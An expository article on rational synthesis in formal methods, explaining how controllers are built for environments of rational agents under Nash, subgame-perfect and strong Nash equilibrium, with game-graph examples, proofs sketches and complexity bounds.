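# Nash, subgame-perfect and strong Nash equilibrium in synthesis against rational environments

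## Synthesis when the environment has goals of its own

In formal methods, rational synthesis is the task of automatically constructing a controller for a system whose environment consists of other agents with their own goals. The designer cannot control those agents and so assumes, as in game theory, that they settle into an equilibrium, a combination of strategies they have no reason to leave. Equilibrium has several definitions, and a controller that is correct under one can be wrong under another. Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one player who changes strategy alone. Subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires threats to be credible, and strong Nash equilibrium rules out gains by groups that change strategies together.

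### The hostile environment

In ordinary synthesis, a designer specifies what a system should do, and an algorithm either produces such a system or reports that none exists. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2010), which introduced the rational version, traces the question to Alonzo Church and its modern form to Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner. The systems are reactive, meaning that they run indefinitely, reading inputs from the environment and responding with outputs. Since the system chooses only the outputs, it has to satisfy the specification for every possible sequence of inputs.

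That makes synthesis a game between two players, where the first picks the outputs and the second picks the inputs. The first player wins if the resulting run satisfies the specification, and otherwise the second player wins. A correct controller is a winning strategy for the first player, one that wins whatever the second player does.

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam that must never flood. The dam decides when to release water, and its opponent decides when it rains and when the grid requests power. If the dam stays at a high water level, rain may come before the next power request, and then nothing can prevent a flood. So the winning strategy is to release water whenever the level is high and the dam has the choice. A strategy that prevents floods against an opponent who picks the worst possible weather also prevents them in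 whatever weather actually arrives, even though real weather isn't trying to cause floods.

Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, call the hostile assumption simple and sound for this reason. Its drawback is that there may be no winning strategy, even when a good controller exists for the environment the system will actually meet. For example, a server's clients want to be served and have no interest in making the server fail, so a controller that works for such clients may be enough. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) adds that when systems interact with autonomous robots and human operators, it is hard to model in detail how these agents behave, but often feasible to state their goals.

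One older remedy is to weaken the specification so that the system only has to win when the environment achieves its own goal. Brenguier and colleagues point out that the controller can then satisfy the specification by sabotaging the environment. Another remedy is to assume full cooperation and construct the system and environment together. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that the resulting system is guaranteed to work only with that environment. Rationality is an assumption of intermediate strength. It also allows the environment to have parts with different goals, whereas the two-player model treats everything outside the system as a single opponent. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) describes this simplification as often too crude.

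### Games on graphs

The formal model is a game played with one token on a game graph, which consists of finitely many vertices, edges between them, and players numbered 0 to n. Player 0 is the system, and players 1 to n make up the environment. The token starts on an initial vertex and moves along edges forever, so every vertex needs at least one outgoing edge. In a turn-based game, each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge whenever the token is there. In a concurrent game, all players choose actions simultaneously, and the combination of actions determines the next vertex.

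A play is an infinite path of the token, and a history is a finite initial piece of a play. Real systems eventually stop, but we define plays as infinite because it is hard to put an upper bound on, say, the number of power requests a dam will receive in its working life.

A strategy for player i is a function that prescribes a choice after every history where it is player i's turn. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex. A finite-memory strategy may also depend on the state of a finite-state machine that updates during the play, and a real program can do no more than this. For example, "turn left on the first visit and right on the second" needs memory because the vertex is the same both times.

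A profile σ = (σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ) assigns one strategy to each player. Strategies here are deterministic, so each profile produces exactly one play, called its outcome.

Each player has an objective, which is a set of plays. The player wins if the outcome belongs to this set and loses otherwise. Objectives may overlap, so a play can have several winners, and it can also have none. Four kinds of objective recur throughout the subject. A delivery robot, Brice's example for the third kind (parity), can illustrate all four.

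- **Reachability:** the play visits a target set at least once. The robot gets to its charging station at some point.
- **Büchi:** the play visits a target set infinitely often. The robot keeps coming back to the warehouse.
- **Parity:** every vertex has a number, its colour, and the player wins if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. This can express priorities. Suppose that the robot serves a castle, which has paid for premium delivery, and an apartment block. If parcels for the castle keep arriving, it must keep delivering to the castle; if they stop, the same rule applies to the block. Colour 0 marks a delivery to the castle, 1 the arrival of a parcel for the castle, 2 a delivery to the block, 3 the arrival of a parcel for the block, and 4 everything else.
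- **LTL:** a formula of linear temporal logic describes the winning plays. The logic adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). The formula G(request → F delivery) states that a delivery eventually follows every request.

A Büchi objective is a parity objective with only the colours 0 and 1. In LTL it is written GF p ("always eventually p"), which means that p holds infinitely often.

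The 2010 paper starts from LTL formulas, without a graph. Each player controls its own true-or-false variables, and at every step all players set their variables simultaneously. Kupferman and Shenwald (2022), in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, observe that this is a special case of a concurrent game in which the vertices are the possible settings of the variables.

### Two peers

Fisman and colleagues motivate their definition with a peer-to-peer network of two players, the system and one partner. At each step player i sets two variables, uᵢ ("player i tries to upload") and dᵢ ("player i tries to download"). A download works only while the other side uploads. Both players want to download infinitely often, and neither gets anything out of uploading. In LTL, with 1−i standing for the other player, the objective of player i is

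φᵢ = GF(dᵢ ∧ u₁₋ᵢ).

No controller can achieve φ₀ against a hostile partner. The partner can keep u₁ false at every step, so d₀ ∧ u₁ is never true, whatever the system does. Ordinary synthesis therefore reports failure.

Weakening the specification to φ₁ → φ₀ (the system has to win only if its partner does) makes the problem solvable, but a controller can satisfy this specification by sabotaging the partner, as Brenguier and colleagues warn. A controller that never uploads makes φ₁ false, so the implication holds whether or not the system ever downloads anything.

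In tit for tat, the controller uploads at the first step and then copies whether player 1 uploaded one step earlier, so u₀ at step k equals u₁ at step k−1. It also keeps d₀ true at every step. (Fisman and colleagues state only the uploading rule, but the controller must also download to receive player 1's uploads.) Suppose that player 1 achieves its objective. Then u₀ is true infinitely often. Except at the first step, u₀ is true only if player 1 uploaded one step earlier, so u₁ is also true infinitely often. Since d₀ is always true, φ₀ holds.

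So far this shows only that φ₁ implies φ₀, which also holds for the controller that never uploads. Unlike that controller, tit for tat lets player 1 win, for instance by uploading and downloading at every step. A partner that pursues its own objective will therefore achieve it, and whenever it does, the system wins too.

### The game that remains

The argument depended on the designer fixing the controller first and the partner then responding to it. Fisman and colleagues build this order into the model. Once the controller σ₀ is fixed, player 0 has exactly one permitted action after every history, so only n of the n + 1 players still have decisions to make. The equilibrium concept applies to the game among these n environment players.

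A 0-fixed equilibrium is a profile (σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ) in which σ₁, …, σₙ form an equilibrium of the game that remains when the controller, player 0, keeps to σ₀. Only the environment players may deviate. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) describes player 0 as a leader who announces a strategy and the others as followers who respond to it.

The system is exempt from the equilibrium condition that the environment players must satisfy. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives*, justify this on the natural grounds that the designer can trust the system to carry out the prescribed strategy. A deployed program does not deviate from its code when a different move would serve its objective better. The system, unlike the environment players, can therefore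 commit to actions that would hurt its own objective if the occasion for them arose.

With a single environment player, as in the network of two peers, the remaining game has one player, and equilibrium means little more than that this player wins if it can. With two or more, each environment player's best choice can depend on what the others do. The game may then have many equilibria, with different results for the system.

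### Suggesting an equilibrium, or facing all of them

When there are several equilibria, the literature has two answers to which one the designer should expect, and each leads to its own synthesis problem. We write γ for the chosen equilibrium concept.

Cooperative synthesis, the problem that Fisman and colleagues defined in 2010, asks for a complete profile. The designer constructs the controller and suggests a strategy to every environment player. The profile has to be a 0-fixed γ-equilibrium, and the system has to win its outcome:

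∃σ₀ ∃σ₁ … ∃σₙ : (σ is a 0-fixed γ-equilibrium) **and** (player 0 wins the outcome of σ).

Non-cooperative synthesis asks for the controller alone. Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi proposed it in 2014 and developed it further in *Synthesis with rational environments* (2016). The environment players may now settle on any equilibrium they like, and the system has to win in every one:

∃σ₀ ∀σ₁ … ∀σₙ : **if** (σ is a 0-fixed γ-equilibrium) **then** (player 0 wins the outcome of σ).

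Kupferman and colleagues call this "strong rational synthesis". The name is unfortunate, because it has nothing to do with strong Nash equilibrium.

In the network of two peers, tit for tat solves both the cooperative and the non-cooperative problem, but a controller that never uploads solves only the cooperative one. Suppose this controller is combined with the suggestion that player 1 upload at every step. The system then downloads forever. Player 1 loses whatever it does, so it has no incentive to deviate, and cooperative synthesis accepts the profile. The profile meets the formal definition, but it is hard to believe that player 1 would follow it. Kupferman and colleagues concede that an agent whose objective fails anyway has no incentive to follow any particular strategy, and they take this as one reason to study graded payoffs. Non-cooperative synthesis rejects the controller because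 there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 never uploads, and the system then downloads nothing.

The gap can also exist when all players could win. In another example from the 2016 paper, players 1 and 2 share files through a system that grants downloads. Both want to download infinitely often. The system's objective is that both upload infinitely often and that neither ever downloads unless the other uploaded one step before. Suppose the controller grants a download whenever the second condition allows it. If players 1 and 2 both play tit for tat, all three players win, and the profile is a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium. If neither ever uploads, the system loses, but the profile is still a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium because a player who starts uploading alone enables downloads only for the other player.

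The non-cooperative problem has a solution here, although Kupferman and colleagues conclude otherwise. Their argument rules out only that one controller, and a different one works. It grants downloads to both players as long as both upload at every step. The first time only one of them uploads, it grants downloads to that player forever and never again to the other. If both fail to upload at the same step, neither gets another download. A player who uploads at every step therefore wins whatever the other does. So both players win in every Nash equilibrium, which is possible only if both upload at every step, and then the system wins too. This solution relies on player 0, the system, being exempt from the equilibrium condition. Rewarding a lone uploader would break the system's own rule about downloads, but this never happens in equilibrium, and the definition does not require that the system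 would be willing to do it.

Whether a designer should solve the cooperative or the non-cooperative problem depends on the environment. Fisman and colleagues defend the cooperative version with the example of a standard published by a recognised authority such as the IEEE. A programmer who implements a published protocol expects to interact with other programs that implement it too, and if the protocol is an equilibrium, there is no incentive to write a program that departs from it. The assumption that others will follow a suggested strategy looks much weaker when they are strangers who choose for themselves. The designer may have no way to suggest a strategy to them, and even with one, they may prefer another strategy that serves them equally well. Almagor, Kupferman and Perelli (2018), in *Synthesis of Controllable Nash Equilibria in Quantitative Objective Games*, explain in economic terms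 that the cooperative designer can count on the best equilibrium, while the non-cooperative designer has to reckon with the worst.

Real environments can be mixed, so Kupferman and Shenwald generalise the definition to let the designer suggest strategies to some environment players while the others choose their own. They also require that at least one equilibrium exist, because the "if … then" condition above holds vacuously when a controller leaves the environment with none. For Nash equilibrium, this requirement makes no difference in turn-based games with the objectives described above, where an equilibrium always exists, but it can matter in concurrent games.

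### The concept as an input

Both definitions leave the equilibrium concept γ open, so the designer has to supply it along with the objectives. Fisman and colleagues solve the cooperative problem for any concept that can be written in Extended Strategy Logic, whose formulas can quantify over strategies and histories of a game. Besides Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium, they consider dominant strategies, under which each player's strategy must do at least as well for that player as any alternative, whatever the others do. Many games have no such strategies, because the choice that wins against one behaviour of the other players loses against another.

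## Nash equilibrium: no single player gains by deviating

Nash equilibrium requires much less than an equilibrium in dominant strategies. Each player's strategy only has to be a best reply to the strategies the others actually use.

Write Oᵢ for the objective of player i, and (σ₋ᵢ, τ) for the profile σ after player i has replaced its strategy by τ. A profile σ is a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium if, for every environment player i = 1, …, n and every strategy τ of player i,

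outcome(σ₋ᵢ, τ) ∈ Oᵢ ⟹ outcome(σ) ∈ Oᵢ.

In a Nash equilibrium, a player can win by deviating only if it was already winning. Since players either win or lose, a winner has nothing to gain, and we only need to check losers' deviations.

The ordinary definition of Nash equilibrium also requires that the system (i = 0) cannot gain by deviating. Feinstein and Kupferman (2026), in *Memory Requirements in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, observe that this makes no difference in cooperative synthesis, because the system wins in the suggested outcome and would have no reason to deviate even if it could. It does matter in non-cooperative synthesis, where we must also consider equilibria in which the system loses.

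### Punishment

Suppose the players have agreed on a play ρ that player i loses. Player i can leave ρ whenever the token is at one of its own vertices. In a turn-based game everyone knows who deviated, because only the owner of a vertex can move the token from there. All the other players, including the system, can then punish player i by abandoning their own objectives and spending the rest of the game keeping player i from winning.

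Whether it works depends on a two-player game between player i and all the other players, who act as a single opponent. Let Wᵢ be the set of vertices from which player i has a winning strategy in this game. With the objectives used here, such games are determined, meaning that exactly one side has a winning strategy from each vertex. So from any vertex outside Wᵢ, the other players have a joint strategy that makes player i lose whatever it does.

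For Büchi and parity objectives, the first finitely many steps of a play never affect who wins. This gives a simple test for whether a play can result from an equilibrium:

> A play ρ is the outcome of some 0-fixed Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every environment player i that loses ρ, none of the vertices on ρ owned by i are in Wᵢ.

To see why, suppose first that a losing player i owns such a vertex v. Player i can follow ρ as far as v and then switch to the strategy that wins from there. This strategy wins whatever the other players do, so player i gains by deviating and the profile is not an equilibrium.

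Now suppose no losing player owns such a vertex. Let everyone follow ρ, and if player i leaves it at some vertex, let the others switch to the joint strategy that beats player i from there. A loser who deviates still loses, so this profile is an equilibrium with outcome ρ.

Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis*, use a version of the test in which ρ must avoid all of Wᵢ, not just the vertices in Wᵢ that player i owns. The two versions are equivalent because if the token is at another player's vertex in Wᵢ, it stays in Wᵢ at least until player i's next turn, and if that turn never comes, player i wins.

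The test also works for reachability, since a player that loses ρ never reaches its target. For safety objectives, where a player wins if the play never leaves a given set of vertices, the test applies only to the part of ρ before the play first leaves that set, because after that the player can no longer win.

Condurache and colleagues give an example with three vertices, which we call a, b and c. Player 1 owns a and can stay there or move to b. The system owns b and can stay there or move to c, where the play remains. The system wants to visit b, and player 1 wants to visit c. Here W₁ contains only c, because the system could stay at b forever. The play a, b, b, b, … therefore passes the test. Player 1 loses but cannot force a win from a. The play that stays at a forever also passes, and both players lose.

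Nash equilibrium assumes that players, including those in the environment, will punish a deviation even if they have no reason to and would fail their own objectives by doing so. Subgame-perfect equilibrium removes this assumption.

### Finding an equilibrium in which the system wins

The test reduces cooperative synthesis to a search for a path:

1. Guess a set of winners that includes the system.
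2. For every environment player i outside this set, compute Wᵢ by solving the two-player game, and delete the vertices in Wᵢ from the graph.
3. Look for a path from the initial vertex through the remaining graph that satisfies the objectives of all the guessed winners.

If there is such a path, the punishing strategies from the two-player games turn it into a complete profile. A player outside the guessed set may happen to win as well, which does no harm because winners have no reason to deviate. (For safety objectives, the deletions in step 2 apply only until the player has lost.)

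We use complexity classes to describe how hard this is. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE allows polynomial memory, EXPTIME allows exponential time, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

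With n environment players there are 2ⁿ possible sets of winners. If n is fixed, an algorithm can try them all. If n is part of the input, a nondeterministic algorithm can instead guess the set, which puts the problem in NP. Condurache and colleagues show that cooperative synthesis is NP-complete for reachability, safety, parity and co-Büchi objectives. Under a co-Büchi objective, a player wins if the play visits a given set only finitely often.

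Büchi objectives are an exception because they have a polynomial algorithm, which Condurache and colleagues credit to Ummels. No guess is necessary, because a path that keeps returning to more vertices satisfies at least as many Büchi objectives. We can start with the largest sets of vertices in which a path can circulate forever, find which players would lose there, delete their regions Wᵢ and repeat with what is left. Each round can only add losers, so the process soon stops. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) also classifies the problem as polynomial for Büchi objectives and NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi.

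The hardness proof for safety objectives shows why many players make the problem difficult. Condurache and colleagues start from a Boolean formula, a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z", and create one environment player for each clause. The system first chooses a truth value for every variable by moving the token through a "true" or "false" vertex. The token then reaches the clause players one after another. Each can pass it on towards a final vertex, which is safe for the system and unsafe for all the clause players, or divert it to an exit, which is unsafe only for the system.

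The vertex "x is true" is unsafe for every player whose clause contains x, and the vertex "x is false" is unsafe for every player whose clause contains "not x". A player whose clause is satisfied has therefore already lost when the token arrives and gains nothing by diverting it. A player whose clause is not satisfied has been safe so far and wins by diverting the token. The system can therefore win in an equilibrium only if all the clauses can be satisfied at once, and deciding whether they can is the standard NP-complete problem.

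In concurrent games, identifying the deviator can be harder. If players see only which vertex the token reaches, an unexpected move may leave several suspects, and the other players need a response that punishes whichever suspect deviated. This hardly changes the complexity of the problem. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) cites results by Bouyer and colleagues, who found that the problem is still polynomial for Büchi objectives and NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi. For parity objectives it is slightly harder than NP, but can be solved in polynomial time with one batch of queries to an NP oracle.

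### Remembering whom to punish

Players may need memory in an equilibrium even when no objective requires it on its own. One reason is that a single strategy may have to serve several objectives. Feinstein and Kupferman give an example with two players and Büchi objectives. Player 1 either stays forever at a vertex where it wins and the system loses, or hands the token to the system. The system then repeatedly chooses between a vertex that it wants to visit infinitely often and one that player 1 wants to visit infinitely often. If the system always makes the same choice, either it loses, or player 1 loses and would gain by staying at its first vertex. If the system alternates, both win, but alternating requires two memory states.

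Players may also need memory to punish deviations, because the response depends on who deviated. Feinstein and Kupferman prove that in games with k players, counting the system, every environment player may need k−2 memory states, one for each of the other environment players.

Their proof uses the following game. The token starts on a road of vertices d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, where n = k−1 is the number of environment players and player i owns dᵢ. The road leads from dₙ to a final vertex where only the system wins. At dᵢ, player i can move the token along the road or to a vertex cⱼ owned by another environment player j. Player j then sends the token to one of the vertices s₁, …, sₙ, where it stays. At sₘ, every environment player except player m wins.

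The system wins only if the token goes all the way along the road, in which case all the environment players lose. To keep player i on the road, player j must choose sᵢ if player i deviates. With three environment players, player 3 has to choose s₁ if player 1 left the road and s₂ if player 2 did. The token is at c₃ in both cases, so player 3 has to remember where the token came from. If player 3 had only one memory state and always chose s₁, player 2 could move to c₃ and win.

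The same argument works for any n. A player with fewer than n−1 memory states has fewer than n−1 possible responses at its vertex, so at least one of the other players can deviate to that vertex without punishment.

This lower bound matches an upper bound from Ummels. Whenever a suitable equilibrium exists, there is one in which every player's memory is at most linear in k. Feinstein and Kupferman state this bound for Büchi games, but *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2023) seems to disagree. It gives a bound quadratic in the number of players for reachability and safety games, and shows that no bound for Büchi games can be independent of the size of the graph.

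This is probably because memory works differently. In Feinstein and Kupferman's model, the memory reads every edge the token takes, so it immediately detects when a player leaves the agreed path. A memory that reads only vertices may also have to store where the token was supposed to go next, which takes more memory on larger graphs.

In the road game, the environment players have to do all the punishing because the system never has a choice to make. When the system can punish, it can sometimes do all the punishing itself. Suppose that all objectives are Büchi, or all are reachability, and that a cooperative solution exists when the environment players are restricted to memoryless strategies, even when they deviate. Feinstein and Kupferman prove that a solution then also exists without this restriction. In that solution, the environment players keep their memoryless strategies, and the system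 follows the agreed play and punishes any player who deviates from it.

Under Nash equilibrium, giving a rational environment more memory never makes the cooperative problem unsolvable. Giving a hostile environment more memory can only make the system's task harder. The results change again when groups can deviate, and punishing those deviations can require exponential memory.

The need for memory comes from requiring particular players to win, not from equilibrium itself. Alluwaym and colleagues prove that reachability, safety and Büchi games always have an equilibrium without memory if players may choose moves at random, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. However, the system may lose in that equilibrium.

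### When every equilibrium has to be good

In the non-cooperative problem, the system has to win in every equilibrium compatible with its controller. A natural first attempt would reuse the test by having the system play against all the environment players together, with the objective of winning every play that passes the test.

The game with vertices a, b and c shows why this fails. A controller that moves from b to c solves the non-cooperative problem in this game. Player 1 then wins by moving to b, so it does so in every equilibrium, and the system wins too. But in the two-player game, the opponent can stay forever at a. That play passes the test, and the system loses it whatever its controller would have done at b.

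The test determines whether a play is the outcome of an equilibrium for some controller. Staying at a is stable if the controller would stay at b, but not if it would move on to c. So once we fix a controller σ₀, we must instead check, for the plays compatible with it, whether a losing player can force a win against the other environment players while the system follows σ₀.

Condurache and colleagues call a history along a play a good deviation point for player i if player i loses the play but could have forced a win, in this sense, from that history. They prove that σ₀ solves the non-cooperative problem exactly when the system wins every play compatible with σ₀ that has no good deviation point for any player. The system can therefore lose a play if some environment player could have gained by deviating from it.

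The proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard uses this freedom. It starts from a formula whose variables alternate between "there is" and "for all", such as ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ …, followed by a list of clauses. The system chooses the values of the "there is" variables, and a player B chooses the others. Each literal, such as "x₁ is true", has its own player. When the token passes through a literal's vertex, that literal's player can stop the game at a vertex where everyone wins. If nobody stops the game, B picks a clause and the system picks a literal from it. Everyone then wins except the system and that literal's player.

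If the literal the system picks is true, the play passed through that literal's player's vertex earlier. That player loses but could have stopped the game and won, so the play isn't an equilibrium outcome and doesn't count against the controller. If B has made every literal in the clause false, the play never visited the vertex of the literal the system picks. That literal's player had no chance to deviate, so the play is an equilibrium outcome in which the system loses. The controller can therefore succeed exactly when the formula is true.

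To solve the problem, Condurache and colleagues represent a controller as an infinite tree with one node for every history, labelled with the controller's move there. They then build a tree automaton, a finite-state machine that reads such trees, which accepts exactly the controllers that solve the problem. Each state of the automaton contains two sets of players: those that are supposed to have a winning strategy from the current node, and those that have already passed a good deviation point. There are exponentially many such pairs, but only polynomially many can occur along one branch. For the simpler objectives, this keeps the algorithm within polynomial memory. If the number of players is fixed, the number of pairs is constant and the algorithm takes polynomial time.

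Condurache and colleagues give the following bounds for turn-based games:

| Objectives | Cooperative, any number of players | Cooperative, fixed number | Non-cooperative, any number | Non-cooperative, fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| Parity | NP-complete | in UP ∩ coUP | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | in PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard |

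UP ∩ coUP is a part of NP that also contains the problem of solving ordinary two-player parity games. For parity objectives and a fixed number of players, cooperative synthesis is about as hard as ordinary synthesis, since the main work is to compute the regions Wᵢ. The non-cooperative problem is harder, as it is already NP-hard with three players and coNP-hard with four (coNP contains the problems for which "no" answers are easy to check). Unless P = NP, it therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm even for three players. The exact complexity remains open in both non-cooperative parity cases.

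*The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) obtains the same non-cooperative bounds for reachability and Büchi when players move simultaneously. The gap between cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis can be much wider when preferences are richer than winning or losing. For one very general class of preferences, *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* shows that cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete but non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable.

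### LTL objectives and a miscounted exponential

When the objectives are LTL formulas, researchers first solved both problems by translating them into Strategy Logic, which has variables for strategies. Write φᵢ(y) for "the outcome of profile y satisfies φᵢ". The following formula then states that y is a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium:

Nash(y) = ⋀ᵢ ∀zᵢ (φᵢ(y₋ᵢ, zᵢ) → φᵢ(y)),

where i ranges over the environment players and zᵢ over the strategies to which player i might deviate. Cooperative synthesis becomes

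∃y₀ ∃y₁ … ∃yₙ (φ₀(y) ∧ Nash(y)).

Fisman and colleagues prove that (d+1)-fold exponential time is enough for a formula that switches d times between "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). They handle quantifiers with tree automata, and each switch can make the automaton exponentially larger. The cooperative formula has one switch, from the ∃ in front to the ∀ inside Nash(y), so cooperative synthesis can be done in doubly exponential time.

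It cannot be easier in general, because ordinary LTL synthesis is already 2EXPTIME-complete and is a special case. If the only environment player has the objective ¬φ₀, the system wins in an equilibrium exactly when its controller defeats a hostile environment. (A preprint of the 2010 paper gives this player the objective "true" instead. That doesn't work for cooperative synthesis, because such a player would follow any suggestion, including one that helps the system.)

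The non-cooperative formula is

∃y₀ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ (Nash(y) → φ₀(y)).

Kupferman and colleagues count one switch here too, and conclude in their 2016 paper that the problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete. Kupferman and Shenwald reported in 2022 that a careful analysis of the 2016 algorithm gives triply exponential time.

The quantifiers show where the extra exponential comes from. Nash(y) now stands to the left of an implication, so "Nash(y) → φ₀(y)" means "y is not an equilibrium, or the system wins". And y is not an equilibrium if

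⋁ᵢ ∃zᵢ (φᵢ(y₋ᵢ, zᵢ) ∧ ¬φᵢ(y)).

Moving all negations inwards turns the "for all" inside Nash(y) into "there is". The full pattern is then ∃∀∃, which has two switches, so the general theorem gives only a triply exponential time bound. Fisman and colleagues had specified in 2010 that one should count switches after moving the negations inwards.

The 2016 theorem is still correct. Kupferman and Shenwald prove the doubly exponential bound with a different algorithm that avoids the last quantifier. In the formula, the deviation zᵢ may depend on the complete strategies of all the other players. This isn't necessary in a turn-based game, because from a good deviation point, player i has one strategy that wins whatever the other environment players do. The algorithm can therefore choose the deviations together with the controller, before considering what the environment does.

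The automaton reads trees whose labels contain the controller's moves and a certificate. For every play that the system loses, the certificate identifies a losing player, a point where that player should have deviated, and the winning strategy it should have used. The automaton only has to check these labels along all branches. Its size is exponential in the LTL formulas, and deciding whether it accepts any tree adds another exponential, so the procedure is doubly exponential overall.

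Certificates are more complicated when players move simultaneously, because the deviation that helps player i may depend on what the others choose. For every combination of actions, the label has to specify who should deviate and how. It also has to include an equilibrium, since a concurrent game may have none. Kupferman and Shenwald show that the doubly exponential bound still holds, and their result also covers the original setting of Fisman and colleagues.

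They also show that both problems take polynomial time in the size of the game graph and doubly exponential time in the objectives of the environment players. Cooperative synthesis, however, takes only singly exponential time in the system's own objective, which is less than ordinary LTL synthesis, because the system has to win only the suggested outcome. The profile still has to defeat every deviation by the losing players. Non-cooperative synthesis lacks this advantage, because if the only environment player has the objective "true", every profile is an equilibrium and the controller has to win whatever the environment does, as in ordinary synthesis.

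## Subgame-perfect equilibrium: threats must be credible

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a punishment that the punisher would have no reason to carry out. Bruyère and colleagues show this with a small reachability game in which player 1 and the system both want to reach a goal. Player 1 first sends the token left or right, and the system then makes the last move. After a left move, the system can choose between the goal and a dead end. After a right move, it can reach only dead ends.

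For now, let the system deviate like any other player. Suppose that player 1 goes right, and that the system would choose the dead end if the token were on the left. This is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 can't gain by going left, because the system would not move to the goal. The system can't gain either, because the token never reaches the left. So both players lose, even though they want the same thing and could reach it in two moves.

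The system's plan for the left side is a non-credible threat. If the token reached that side, the system could win by moving to the goal and would have no reason to choose the dead end. Nash equilibrium permits such plans because it only compares plays from the start of the game, and a player's choice at a vertex the play never visits does not affect that player's own result.

Another example is the ultimatum game, in which player 1 demands a share x between 0 and 1 and player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 accepts, player 1 gets x and player 2 gets 1−x. Otherwise both get nothing. Fisman and colleagues point out that the players are in a Nash equilibrium if player 1 demands everything and player 2 rejects every demand. Yet player 2's threat to reject every demand is not credible, because if player 1 demanded only 0.9, player 2 would lose 0.1 by rejecting. In their view, Nash equilibrium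 suits games in which players choose without knowing what the others have chosen. In synthesis, players see earlier moves and can respond to them.

### Equilibrium after every history

The economist Reinhard Selten addressed this problem in 1965 by requiring an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the game that remains after a history h. It starts at the last vertex of h, and each player uses the part of its strategy that applies after h. A player wins the subgame if the whole play, including h, satisfies its objective. For example, a player who reached its target during h has already won.

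A subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that the profile never reaches, even those that begin only after several players have deviated. The initial vertex alone is a history, and the subgame that follows it is the whole game, so every SPE is a Nash equilibrium.

In the game with the goal, the threatening profile is not an SPE, because in the subgame after player 1 goes left, the system gains by switching from the dead end to the goal. In an SPE, the system chooses the goal there, so player 1 goes left and wins.

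### Whose threats must be credible

In rational synthesis, only the environment players have to satisfy this condition. Write outcome(σ | h) for the play that begins with h and then continues as the profile σ prescribes. A profile σ is a 0-fixed SPE if, for every history h compatible with σ₀, every environment player i and every strategy τ of player i,

outcome((σ₋ᵢ, τ) | h) ∈ Oᵢ ⟹ outcome(σ | h) ∈ Oᵢ.

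A history h is compatible with σ₀ if all the system's moves in h agree with σ₀. The environment players may have deviated any number of times in h.

Because the system is committed to its controller, the other players can believe its threats. In the game with the goal, the threatening profile is therefore a 0-fixed SPE, although it is not an ordinary SPE. If the controller always chooses the dead end on the left, player 1 loses whatever it does, so going right is no worse than going left. This commitment is bad for the system, which would win with a controller that chooses the goal on the left, because player 1's only subgame-perfect response would then be to go left. Commitment can also help the system, as with the file-sharing controller that rewards a lone uploader even though doing so goes against the controller's own objective.

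Suppose the second move belongs instead to another environment player, player 2, who also wants to reach the goal. The system has the same objective but no moves. The threat to choose the dead end comes from player 2, who has made no commitment. The profile in which player 1 goes right is still a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium, but it isn't a 0-fixed SPE, because player 2 would choose the goal if the token were on the left.

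### Every controller has a subgame-perfect response

For parity and reachability objectives, every controller σ₀ has at least one 0-fixed SPE, a result that Bruyère and colleagues credit to Michael Ummels. A controller therefore can't pass the non-cooperative test merely because the environment has no equilibrium. With graded payoffs, some controllers may have no 0-fixed SPE.

Backward induction finds an SPE in a finite game. It starts with the last decisions, picks a best move for the player making each one, and works back to the first decision. An infinite play has no last decision, so backward induction cannot start.

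Checking decisions one at a time doesn't work either. Suppose a player owns two vertices, a and b. From a it can stay or move to b, and from b it has to return to a. It wants to visit b infinitely often, but its strategy is always to stay at a. Changing one decision, or any finite number of them, adds only finitely many visits to b, so the player still loses. Each decision looks optimal given the later ones, but the player could win by changing infinitely many of them.

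### Cooperative synthesis: removing threats in rounds

Cooperative synthesis for parity objectives is NP-complete under SPE, as it is under Nash equilibrium. Brice proves the result using the negotiation function, which removes non-credible threats in rounds.

When each player either wins or loses, we can describe subgame-perfect equilibrium with a label, 0 or 1, on every vertex. Label 1 on a vertex of player i means that player i must win every play that passes through that vertex, since otherwise player i would deviate there. All labels start at 0. In each round, a vertex of player i gets label 1 if no permitted threat can stop player i from winning from there. A threat is permitted if, after each deviation by player i, the players continue with a play in which the owner of every visited vertex labelled 1 wins.

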